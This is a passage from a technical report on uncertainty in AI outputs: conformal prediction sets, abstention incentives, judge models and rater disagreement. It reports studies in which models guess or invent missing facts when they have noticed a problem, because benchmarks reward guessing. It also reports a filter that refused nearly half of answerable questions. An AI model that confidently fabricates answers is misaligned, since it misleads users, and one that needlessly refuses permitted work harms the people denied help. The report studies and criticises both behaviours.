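But the theorem doesn't work in reverse. A model that has learned nothing might give each of ten animals a probability of 0.1 for a clear photograph of a cat, and it would need large sets to reach 90% coverage. The theorem also concerns averages, while the website needs information about individual comments.

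Hagos and Lundström tested the idea on individual images, using eight neural networks, three conformal methods and four datasets with several annotators per image. They measured the rank correlation between set size and the number of different labels that people had given, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also compared set size with the entropy of the model's own probabilities. The table gives the range across networks and methods:

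| Dataset | Correlation with number of human labels | Correlation with the model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet (aerial and satellite images) | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet, relabeled | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Set size therefore followed the model's uncertainty much more closely than it did human disagreement. Less accurate networks also produced larger sets for the same satellite and ImageNet images.

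The number of different labels is a crude measure of ambiguity, since one careless click among 50 adds a label to a clear image. Hagos and Lundström also tried the entropy of the votes, which a single click barely changes, on the two datasets that recorded votes. The correlations were still mostly weak, which may be partly due to the sets themselves. On CIFAR-10H, one method's sets had an average size of 1.04, so nearly all were the same size and their size could not have distinguished clear images from ambiguous ones.

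Walls and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between set size and the entropy of the astronomers' votes, even though they drew the calibration labels from those votes. With so few calibration images, raising the coverage target from 84% to 85% also moved many galaxies from sets of one type to sets of two or three.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models rate summaries from 1 to 5 and built a set of plausible human scores around each rating. Set size had a correlation of 0.576 with the judge's error across all 1,918 observations. Within each quality they rated, the correlation was only 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between the qualities, so it is weak evidence that set size shows which summaries are hard to judge.

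In Gupta and Kumar's method, the size of a set depends only on the judge, the quality being rated and the rating. For each judge and quality, a calibration run produces one maximum distance, and the set contains every score within that distance of the judge's rating. If the distance is 1, a rating of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4} and a rating of 5 gives {4, 5}, which is smaller only because the scale ends at 5. Gupta and Kumar found that different judges tended to have large sets for the same documents, and took this as evidence that those documents are hard to judge. But two judges that give a document similar ratings can have similar set sizes just because those ratings are about equally close to an end of the scale.

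The sets for fluency contained an average of between 4.76 and 4.99 of the five possible scores, although Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries were uniformly fluent. If people rate nearly every summary 5, a judge that always gave a 5 would have very small sets. The large sets here suggest that the judges' ratings were far from the human ratings, not that fluency was ambiguous.

Set size can still be a useful warning of difficulty. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people using prediction sets to label emotions in short texts were less accurate when the sets were larger. But set size also depends on the conformal procedure. With the same model, a less well-tuned procedure raised the average size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. A developer who finds a large set can try a stronger model on the same item. If the set shrinks to one label, the first model was probably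 the problem, but if it stays large, both models may lack the same information.

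## The case for abstaining or asking

A model that lacks the information to justify one answer can decline to answer, pass the item to a person, or ask what the user meant. The argument for this is that a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. For example, a patient with abdominal pain may have an unnecessary operation if a model wrongly tells the physician that it's appendicitis, whereas the physician will order a scan if the model reports that the diagnosis is uncertain.

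### When guessing pays

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is never worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep making up facts partly because developers optimise them for such tests. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under ordinary scoring, each of those answers would score the same as abstaining, and a correct guess would score 1 point.

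Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

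p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A threshold of 0 brings back ordinary scoring.

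Some school examinations already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold and the penalty in the instructions for every question. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess it, and the ranking depends on its size because harsher penalties favor models that abstain more often. A stated threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model uses its confidence to decide when to answer. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. Kalai and colleagues would add thresholds to established tests such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test does little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

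The formula gives no penalty for abstaining, but somebody usually has to deal with the item afterwards. If abstaining loses c points and a wrong answer loses w, answering has the higher expected score when p exceeds (w − c)/(w + 1). With w = 9, the threshold is 0.9 when abstaining loses nothing and 0.8 when it loses 1 point. A website with few moderators should therefore let its filter decide more comments.

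The formula also requires a definition of a right answer. For the curt comment, suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the test compares the model's answer with that of one randomly chosen rater. "Toxic" then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. If the test uses the majority label, or accepts both labels, "toxic" scores 1. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They define an error by the question and the response alone, so they can't determine whether the cellphone answer is an error.

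### Questions with something missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have a false premise, an outdated answer or no known answer, and others are subjective. Others are underspecified, because the user's intention is unclear or the context lacks a necessary fact. For example, a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. The researchers made some of the questions with missing facts by taking problems from mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question.

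A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added caveats, pointed out what was missing or gave only a partial answer. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The main score was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall.

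Surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to write out intermediate steps before answering reduced abstention by an average of 24%. They compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they had been developed. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. When a question left out a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented it. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention on underspecified mathematics problems stayed the same or fell.

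This fits the argument about scoring, because reasoning training usually rewards answers that a program can verify. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiable answers. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example responses, perhaps because few of the examples had missing context. Rewards for guessing are therefore only part of the explanation. An instruction listing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless refusals.

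### Newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. The lowest figure comes from a model with 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises raised that model's abstention rate to 52.7%. After this training, it noticed the missing information in 64.7% of cases, so it sometimes noticed the problem and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones and still fail to abstain.

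To close this gap, Gu and colleagues trained models to first state whether the question is answerable, and to stop if it isn't. The models then abstained almost every time they noticed that something was missing. The reward gives 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question and 0 for answering it. On a complete question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstention −1. A model that is sure a question is complete but doesn't know the answer therefore does better by guessing. The training teaches models to notice missing premises, but on hard questions it strengthens the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

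Gu and colleagues also gave a small bonus to failed attempts at incomplete questions if they stopped early. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a benefit from rewarding efficiency more generally, which is consistent with the earlier finding that longer reasoning can make abstention worse.

Some recent models abstain often, but not always when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right answer available, two ChatGPT 5.6 models declined at most 0.2% of the time, Gemini models about 6%, Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was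 statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model may have good reason to decline a hard question even when the right answer is listed, but if abstention depended mainly on whether any option was right, the rates should have risen far more.

More abstention can also mean more needless refusals. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds a filter that makes a model decline when the estimated probability that a question is underspecified exceeds a threshold. These are the results for one open model, a version of Qwen:

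| Threshold for declining | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.8% | 72.6% | 26.2% |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 64.3% | 31.7% |
| 0.9 | 78.1% | 47.5% | 42.4% |

Even at the highest threshold, the model refused almost half of the questions it should have tried to answer. Instructing the model to abstain when necessary gave slightly better results overall than any setting of the filter.

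### Judges that pass on doubtful comparisons

Abstention is easier to justify for a judge, because a developer can send the items it skips to a stronger model or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models choose the better of two responses, but only when they were confident that most people would agree. To estimate this confidence, the researchers prompted a judge up to five times with different examples of human preferences and averaged its probabilities. A cheap model judged first, and pairs on which its confidence was too low went to a more expensive one. If the last model's confidence was also too low, the system abstained.

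The confidence thresholds came from a calibration set of about 500 pairs with known human preferences. For a single judge, the procedure starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it computes an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people about the pairs it accepts. If the judge disagrees on 5 of 100 accepted pairs, for example, the upper limit is about 9%, which is low enough for a target of 10%. The procedure stops before the limit exceeds the target. The resulting threshold meets the target for at least 90% of possible calibration sets.

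On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It used GPT-4, the most expensive judge, for 17.5% of its verdicts.

*SCOPE* bounds the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives, and measures the judge's doubt by showing it each pair of responses in both orders. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The entropy of that average is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, so the system will probably abstain. With an error limit of 10%, four open models judged 25% to 54% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots, and 43% to 58% of pairs from Chatbot Arena.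 With a limit of 5%, they judged only 2% to 7% of the MT-Bench pairs.

The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches the web when it is unsure and flags the item for human review if the search doesn't help. A search can settle a factual dispute, but not which of two good poems is better.

People tend to disagree more about the pairs on which a judge abstains. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each Chatbot Arena pair. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer for pairs that the system judged, but only 81.5% did for pairs on which it abstained. This suggests that the system abstains for good reasons, but abstaining also removes contested pairs from the results. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on 80% of 600 clear pairs and 50% of 400 contested ones. A's win rate is 68% over all 1,000 pairs, but if the judge abstains on the contested pairs, a developer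 who counts only its verdicts will report 80%. Publishing the share of pairs judged would at least warn readers, and people could judge the other 400. SCOPE excludes ties from its tests, so its error rates don't apply to pairs in which neither response is better.

### Asking what was meant

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. A question with two readings therefore belongs to the same class as one that nobody can answer, even though the user could clarify it in a single reply. The paper's model abstains by writing "I don't know", which is easy for a program to detect but doesn't tell the user what to clarify.

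Asking also has a drawback, because the user has to read the question and reply. Suppose 60% of users who make a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. A model that answers the more common reading satisfies 60% of them. Asking first could satisfy everyone, so it is worthwhile if the extra exchange reduces the value of a right answer by less than 40%. If 95% of users mean the same thing, the reduction has to be less than 5%.

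*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could identify ambiguous questions when prompted to look for them, but rarely asked for clarification when simply answering. They asked even less when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper recommends rewarding clarifying questions in training. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one way to do this, which it attributes to Zhang and colleagues. The method uses simulated users to continue the conversation after each of several clarifying questions, and scores each question by the accuracy of the final answer. The model then learns to favour the questions that scored well and to ask only when necessary.

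In a building task described in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder took an instruction to do "the same thing" literally and found out later that much of the work had to be mirrored. Language models sometimes generated clarification questions, including one that gave the two possible meanings of "the previous one".

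Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, avoid the extra exchange by training the model to list the possible readings in one response, with an answer for each. On ambiguous requests, they reward recall, the share of valid answers that the response includes. On clear requests, they reward precision, the share of included answers that are valid, which discourages the model from inventing alternative readings. The method needs a list of valid answers for each training request but no example clarifying questions. It found more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with. A list works well for two or three readings, but a request with twenty would be easier to clarify with a question.

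### When declining is a mistake

Gu and colleagues call a question answerable only if the information provided supports exactly one valid answer. By that definition, a model asked to name a colour of the rainbow should abstain, even though the task is easy and abstaining fails it. The definition does little harm in their experiments, which concern missing premises, but a developer who applied their reward to the rainbow question would give 1 point for a refusal and 0 for "red". Kalai and colleagues allow a question to have any number of valid responses. "Red" is then almost certain to be right and worth giving at any of their thresholds, provided that the model's confidence is the probability that "red" is correct, not the probability that it picks "red" over "blue".

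Suppose again that the model gives the patient with abdominal pain a 0.55 probability of appendicitis, 0.24 of kidney infection and 0.17 of an inflamed gallbladder. With a threshold of 0.75, the model should decline to name one disease. But the three together have a probability of 0.96, so they make a useful shortlist, and answering "I don't know" would leave out all three. AbstentionBench would probably count a shortlist with a caveat as abstention, so a high score doesn't show whether a model's responses are useful or merely cautious. The model could also ask where the pain is, which may narrow the list, though the patient can't say which disease is the cause.

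Asking suits the curt comment better. If someone asks a chatbot whether "Read the manual before you post" is too rude to send, the chatbot can ask who will read it. A website's filter can't question the author of every comment before publishing it, so it has to pass doubtful ones to a moderator, who can read the rest of the conversation to find out how the remark was meant. But unless the website sets a standard for toxicity, the moderator's verdict only adds one more opinion to the six-to-four split.

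## What is lost when a rater must pick one option

A hard label keeps only the majority answer and a soft label keeps the split, such as six to four, but both usually come from the same forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues object to forcing the choice. A rater who finds "toxic" and "not toxic" equally reasonable for a curt comment has to tick one of them, and is then recorded the same way as a rater who would never have ticked the other.

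They make this argument about choosing judge models. A developer typically compares several candidates' ratings with human ratings on a few hundred items and adopts the candidate that agrees with people most. If the human ratings leave out something the developer needs to know, the developer can choose the wrong judge.

### From response sets to votes

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) split the rater's task into two steps in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy. The rater first decides which options are reasonable, and these form the response set. If the instructions require a single answer, the rater then picks one option from that set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. The response-set distribution, θ, gives the share of raters with each response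 set.

A matrix, F, describes the second step. Each column belongs to one response set and gives the probability that a rater who holds it picks each option. If raters who accept both answers split evenly, the matrix is:

| Option picked | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying F by θ gives each option's share of the votes. Suppose that for another borderline comment, 20% of raters accept only "yes, it's toxic", 50% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. Then "yes" gets 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 of the votes, and "no" gets the other 0.65.

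The multi-label vector, Ω, is the graded target from the start of the report. It gives the probability that a rater finds each option reasonable. Here that probability is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for "no".

The full model also allows for mistakes. A rater's stable response set contains the options she would consistently endorse if she took care. An error matrix, E, gives the probability that she reports a different set. The votes are then F × E × θ. Guerdan and colleagues assume that E and F are the same for every rater of an item. This assumption could fail if, for example, among raters who accept both answers, moderators tend to pick "toxic" and ordinary users tend to pick "not toxic". A matrix estimated from one group would then be wrong for the other.

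### Why the votes don't reveal the response sets

A very different group of raters can produce the same votes:

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Those who accept both pick | Votes for yes | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 50% | 30% | yes or no, evenly | 35% | 50% |
| Second group | 35% | 5% | 60% | always no | 35% | 95% |

Suppose a website blocks a comment when at least 60% of raters find "toxic" a reasonable label. It should publish the comment if its raters resemble the first group and block it if they resemble the second. But when raters must pick one option, 35% pick "toxic" in both cases. Asking more people would measure that 35% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which group the raters resemble.

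The two groups differ in how they choose between acceptable answers, but even a developer who knows exactly how raters make that choice (F) can't tell from the votes how many find each answer reasonable. Suppose she knows that raters who accept both answers split evenly. Out of 100 raters, 35 might accept only "yes" and 65 only "no". Replacing one rater of each kind with two who accept both doesn't change the expected votes. She can do this 35 times, which leaves 30 raters who accept only "no" and 70 who accept both. The share of raters who find "yes" reasonable could therefore be anything from 35% to 70%. If she doesn't know F, it could be as high as 100%, since everyone who voted "no" might also have accepted "yes".

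Guerdan and colleagues prove the general case by counting equations and unknowns. There is one unknown for each response set and one equation for each option. A response set with several options adds an unknown, but its column in F is only a weighted average of the columns for single options. In the table above, (0.5, 0.5) is half of (1, 0) plus half of (0, 1). The equations can therefore have a unique solution in general only if every permitted response set contains exactly one option, in which case F copies θ into the votes. They call such a task fully specified. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes, so real votes are even less informative.

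Unanimous agreement among raters is only weak evidence that no other answer is correct. If ten people are asked to name a colour of the rainbow and all answer "red", each of them may still accept the other six.

Response sets lose information too. Suppose every rater finds both labels reasonable for two comments, but if forced to choose, 90% would call the first one "not toxic" and only 50% would say so of the second. The response sets would be identical, and no threshold could separate the comments. This limits the reply that Guerdan and colleagues give, in their software guide, to the worry that raters will tick everything. They say the developer controls how to resolve indeterminacy through the threshold. A website that wants to know which label most people would choose if they had to pick one should force raters to choose, but the result doesn't measure which labels they find reasonable.

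### How the better judge can lose

A judge also has response sets and a habit of choosing between them, which a developer can measure by running the judge on an item many times. Guerdan and colleagues give an example with two judges, told here with toxicity labels:

| | Accepts only toxic | Accepts only not toxic | Accepts both | Pick when both are acceptable | Picks toxic | Finds toxic reasonable | Finds not toxic reasonable |
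|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | not toxic | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge A | 0% | 60% | 40% | toxic | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% | toxic | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Judge A matches the human votes, so its KL divergence from them is 0, while Judge B's is 0.02. A developer who compares votes will choose Judge A. But Judge B rates each label reasonable exactly as often as people do, and differs from them only in which label it picks when it accepts both. The sum of squared differences between the judge's multi-label vector and the human one is 0 for Judge B and 0.17 for Judge A. (The paper reports 0.01 for Judge A because its calculation uses 60% instead of 100% for "not toxic", but the ranking is the same.) If a website blocks comments that at least half of raters would find reasonable to call toxic, only Judge B makes the decision people would make.

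Guerdan and colleagues also prove that unless two measures of agreement always rise and fall together, they produce opposite rankings for some judges and raters. The proof uses a test made of a single item on which the measures disagree, so it shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in tests with hundreds of items.

### Eleven tasks and nine judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments, four qualities of news summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each judge saw an item under two instructions. One asked for the single option that best applied, and the other asked for all options that could reasonably apply. The researchers report running each judge ten times per item, on about 200 items per task, to estimate the distribution of its answers under each instruction.

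A judge that picks the negative option, such as "not fluent", under forced choice may also include the positive option when allowed to name several. The probability that it does so can be measured. In an earlier round with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that on the fluency of news summaries this probability ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another, so a forced "no" from one doesn't mean the same as a forced "no" from the other.

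The researchers then chose the best judge by each of several measures of agreement and tested the chosen judges on two practical tasks. One was content filtering, scored by how often the judge and the human raters fell on the same side of a threshold. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's outputs that are toxic. Judges chosen by standard measures of agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets. In one example from Guerdan and colleagues, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method.

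The damage varied greatly between tasks. In the round with eight models, the judge with the highest agreement on one task involving sentences, measured by Cohen's kappa, also gave the best estimate of how common the property was. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one measure of agreement with the votes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

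Further tests with 50 artificial judges help explain the pattern. Comparing votes ranked the judges about as well as comparing response sets when people and judges leaned the same way between acceptable options. It failed when people leaned towards one option and judges towards the other, as in the example of Judges A and B.

### Simulated raters

The main weakness is that no person supplied a response set for these experiments. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the rest with a sensitivity parameter, β: the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The share of raters who find "yes" reasonable is then

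share of votes for yes + β × share of votes for no

For the comment with 35% of votes for "yes", a β of 0.23 gives 50%, as in the first group, and a β of 0.92 gives 95%, as in the second. The researchers tested a range of β values taken from the judges' habits. People's habits may fall outside that range or near the bottom of it. The benefit of the response-set measure depends heavily on where they fall, because the best vote-based measure performed nearly as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

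The simulation is also probably simpler than real raters' behavior. It lets a rater who picked "not toxic" also accept "toxic", but not the reverse, and it uses the same β for every item in a task. With a β of 0.3, a friendly comment that nobody called toxic becomes one that 30% of raters could reasonably call toxic, which is hard to believe. The comments in the toxicity task were also not typical, because the researchers selected them for disagreement.

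The response-set measure, which the researchers recommend, also has a built-in advantage because it uses the same simulated response sets that determine which judge performs best on the practical jobs. If those sets are wrong, both the measure and the choice of best judge are wrong.

One result, the reversal on fluency, doesn't depend on a guess about people. It occurred with β set to 0, meaning that no simulated rater accepted an option they hadn't picked. It arose because the judges answered the two instructions differently, and the researchers compared the judges' forced choices with the votes but used their response sets for the practical task. A developer who uses the same forced-choice instruction throughout would avoid that mismatch.

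### Adding a "Maybe" option

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task wherever possible. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "Maybe" and telling raters to always pick it when both answers are reasonable. The first group above would then vote 20% yes, 50% no and 30% maybe, and the second 35%, 5% and 60%, so the two groups' votes would no longer look alike. In the artificial tests, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on one that wasn't. A "Tie" option has a similar role when a judge compares two responses.

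Adding a single "Maybe" option is enough to distinguish every response set only when the task has two options. The toxicity task has three, "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", which can form seven response sets, four of them with more than one option. A rater who hesitates between "toxic" and "very toxic" would tick "Maybe", and so would one who accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic", although the first would block the comment either way and the second might not. Giving each response set its own button would take seven buttons for this task and 31 for a scale from 1 to 5. Guerdan and colleagues faced this problem with the news summaries, which had only eight ratings each on a five-point scale, so they reduced the scale to two options by counting a rating of 4 or 5 as positive.

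Raters may also use "Maybe" to mean "I don't know". A physician who ticks it for appendicitis is probably expressing doubt about a fact, not claiming that "yes" and "no" are both right. The human ratings in the toxicity dataset are ambiguous in another way, because one option combines "no" and "unsure".

### Repairing votes already collected

A developer who already has thousands of forced choices can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample. Guerdan and colleagues suggest about 100 of these paired ratings. If 65 of the 100 raters pick "no" and 15 of those also accept "yes", the estimate of β is 15/65, or about 0.23, and the developer can apply it to the remaining forced choices. In the experiments, judges chosen this way did almost as well as judges chosen with complete response sets.

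A sample of 100 leaves β fairly uncertain. With 65 "no" votes, a 95% interval for β runs from about 0.13 to 0.33. For a comment with 35% of votes for "yes", the share who find "yes" reasonable could then be from about 43% to 57%. The method also assumes that β is the same for every item. This assumption held in these experiments because the simulation gave every item in a task the same β. If real raters are flexible about curt comments and strict about friendly ones, an average β will be too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

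Without paired ratings, the developer can still try different values of β and see whether the conclusion changes. With 35% of votes for "yes" and a threshold of 60%, the website should block the comment only if β is at least 0.25/0.65 = 0.38. If that seems implausibly high, the developer can rely on the votes for this decision. The same check works for a ranking of judges.

The last resort is a better measure of agreement between votes. Guerdan and colleagues found that comparing whole distributions works better than comparing majority labels. In their main text, they prefer forward KL divergence, the same direction that Singh and colleagues used for training.

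A caption in the same paper's appendix contradicts this advice, reporting that the reverse direction is robust and the forward one performs poorly. The software guide recommends a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats people and judges symmetrically. That may be the safest choice in practice, because a judge that never picks some option in ten runs has an estimated probability of 0 for it, which makes the forward KL divergence infinite if even one person picked that option. None of these measures would help the developer choosing between Judges A and B, since Judge A's votes match the human votes perfectly and every divergence gives it a 0.

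### When people can accept several answers

Some researchers have collected response sets, or something close to them, from people. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 online workers answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each of the ten digits for every image they labeled. The researchers avoided the simpler instruction to select all that apply because survey research has found that people tend to tick the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. A separate question about each option makes them consider it. This takes more work, since someone who labels 70 images, the average here, has to give 700 answers.

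If the survey research is right, the "select all" instruction that Guerdan and colleagues gave to judges could underestimate how many options people accept. Pavlovic and colleagues didn't also ask for a single best digit, so their data can't be used to estimate β. On the artificial images, an average of 42% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit, compared with 14% on ordinary handwriting. These figures measure doubt about what an image shows, so they are weak evidence of how often people would accept two verdicts on a comment.

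*GEB-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise the same abstract structure in pictures, stories and mathematical statements, separates these possibilities. Its raters could choose one label, several plausible labels, no suitable label or "insufficient evidence". When the intended label was hidden, 86.1% of answers named it alone and 87.0% included it, so allowing several labels changed agreement with it by less than one percentage point. But raters could see models' predictions throughout, which may have drawn them towards a single answer, and each item was built around one intended label. A curt comment has no intended label, so β could be far higher for toxicity.

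The emotion annotations of *The Old Man and the Sea* come closer to paired ratings. Annotators named a main emotion, which resembles a forced choice, and could add others they also accepted. However, *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that the annotator who left most passages blank also very rarely added a second or third emotion. An estimate of β from that person's labels would be close to 0, whatever the reason for the blanks. Ohman and Koufakou find the differences in labelling density notable because all three annotators were native English speakers from the same research group. A larger and more varied pool might differ even more.

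Response sets also have a selection problem. When raters can tick several options instead of being forced to pick one, we no longer have to guess how they choose among acceptable options, but we don't know how readily they tick a box. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), which extends agreement statistics to sets of labels, counts an unticked option as information. That is reasonable if the rater considered the option and rejected it, but not if she stopped reading after the first plausible one. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* adds that "unclear" should count neither as a rejection of every emotion nor as a missing answer, because the annotator is reporting that she couldn't judge.

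Guerdan and colleagues are more optimistic about careless answers. They argue that even quick, noisy response sets can rank judges reliably, because human mistakes affect only the human side of the comparison. This holds in their artificial tests, where the differences between judges are random and unrelated to the raters' mistakes. It can fail if a judge makes the same mistakes as the raters. Suppose 50% of careful raters would say a comment could reasonably be called toxic, but hurried raters miss an insulting reading and only 35% say so. A judge that gives the correct figure of 50% would appear to be off by 15 points, while one that misses the same insult and gives 30% would appear to be off by only 5.

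Many new datasets still let annotators give only one label per item. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies variation in human labels, yet its annotators had to pick one of three options, explain the choice and rate from 1 to 6 how confident they were that it was correct. For one item, they judged whether "There is a little girl running on the beach" supports the claim that the girl is two years old. An annotator who picks "neutral" with a confidence of 3 may be unsure or may think a second label is just as good. The record doesn't show which unless the written explanation mentions the other label.

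### Measuring the missing number

The dispute turns largely on β for real people, and a fairly simple experiment could measure it. Researchers would take a mixture of clear and contested comments and assign raters at random to two groups. One group would pick a single label, and the other would answer yes or no for each label separately. If v is the share of the first group that picks "toxic" and r is the share of the second group that accepts it, then

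β = (r − v)/(1 − v)

With 35% and 50%, this gives 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. Separate groups prevent a rater's forced choice from influencing the response set, though a smaller third group could give both answers to show how individuals choose.

Some raters should repeat the task a few weeks later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* separates a rater's own view of the right answer from the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable habits and momentary noise. Researchers can separate that noise from the rest only if raters answer the same items again, and they can identify the habits only if they record who gave which answer. They would also run the candidate judges under both instructions and check whether votes and response sets lead them to choose the same judge.

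If β were below about 0.2, or if people and judges tended to favor the same labels among the acceptable ones, developers could keep using their existing votes to choose judges. If β were 0.5 for curt comments and close to 0 for friendly ones, votes would be a poor basis for that choice. A correction based on 100 paired ratings would fail too, because it applies one average to both kinds of comment. Developers would then need response sets, at least for the contested comments.

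## Whether confidence can separate doubt from several right answers

A model's probabilities have much the same limitation as forced choices. Someone who can't settle on a single answer might say "I don't know which is right" about the patient with abdominal pain, "several are right" about the colours of the rainbow, or "it depends what you mean" about the curt comment. These situations call for different responses, but a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them.

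The model that names all seven colours equally often has a high entropy, 1.95, but is never wrong. Uncertainty can also be low when a question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when the series *The Office* ended, which has different answers for the American and British versions. A model that always assumes the American version has an entropy of 0, so its score doesn't show that the user might have meant the British one.

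### Where uncertainty scores go wrong

Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions and used them to test 16 uncertainty measures on five language models. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several right answers, and a third leaves out a necessary detail, such as which building the user means.

To score a measure, they discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with those it rated most uncertain, and checked how many of the remaining answers were right. The prediction rejection ratio is 1 if this removes wrong answers as efficiently as possible and 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as right. The table shows averages over the five models for three of the measures. Semantic density is the share of probability that goes to answers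 close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
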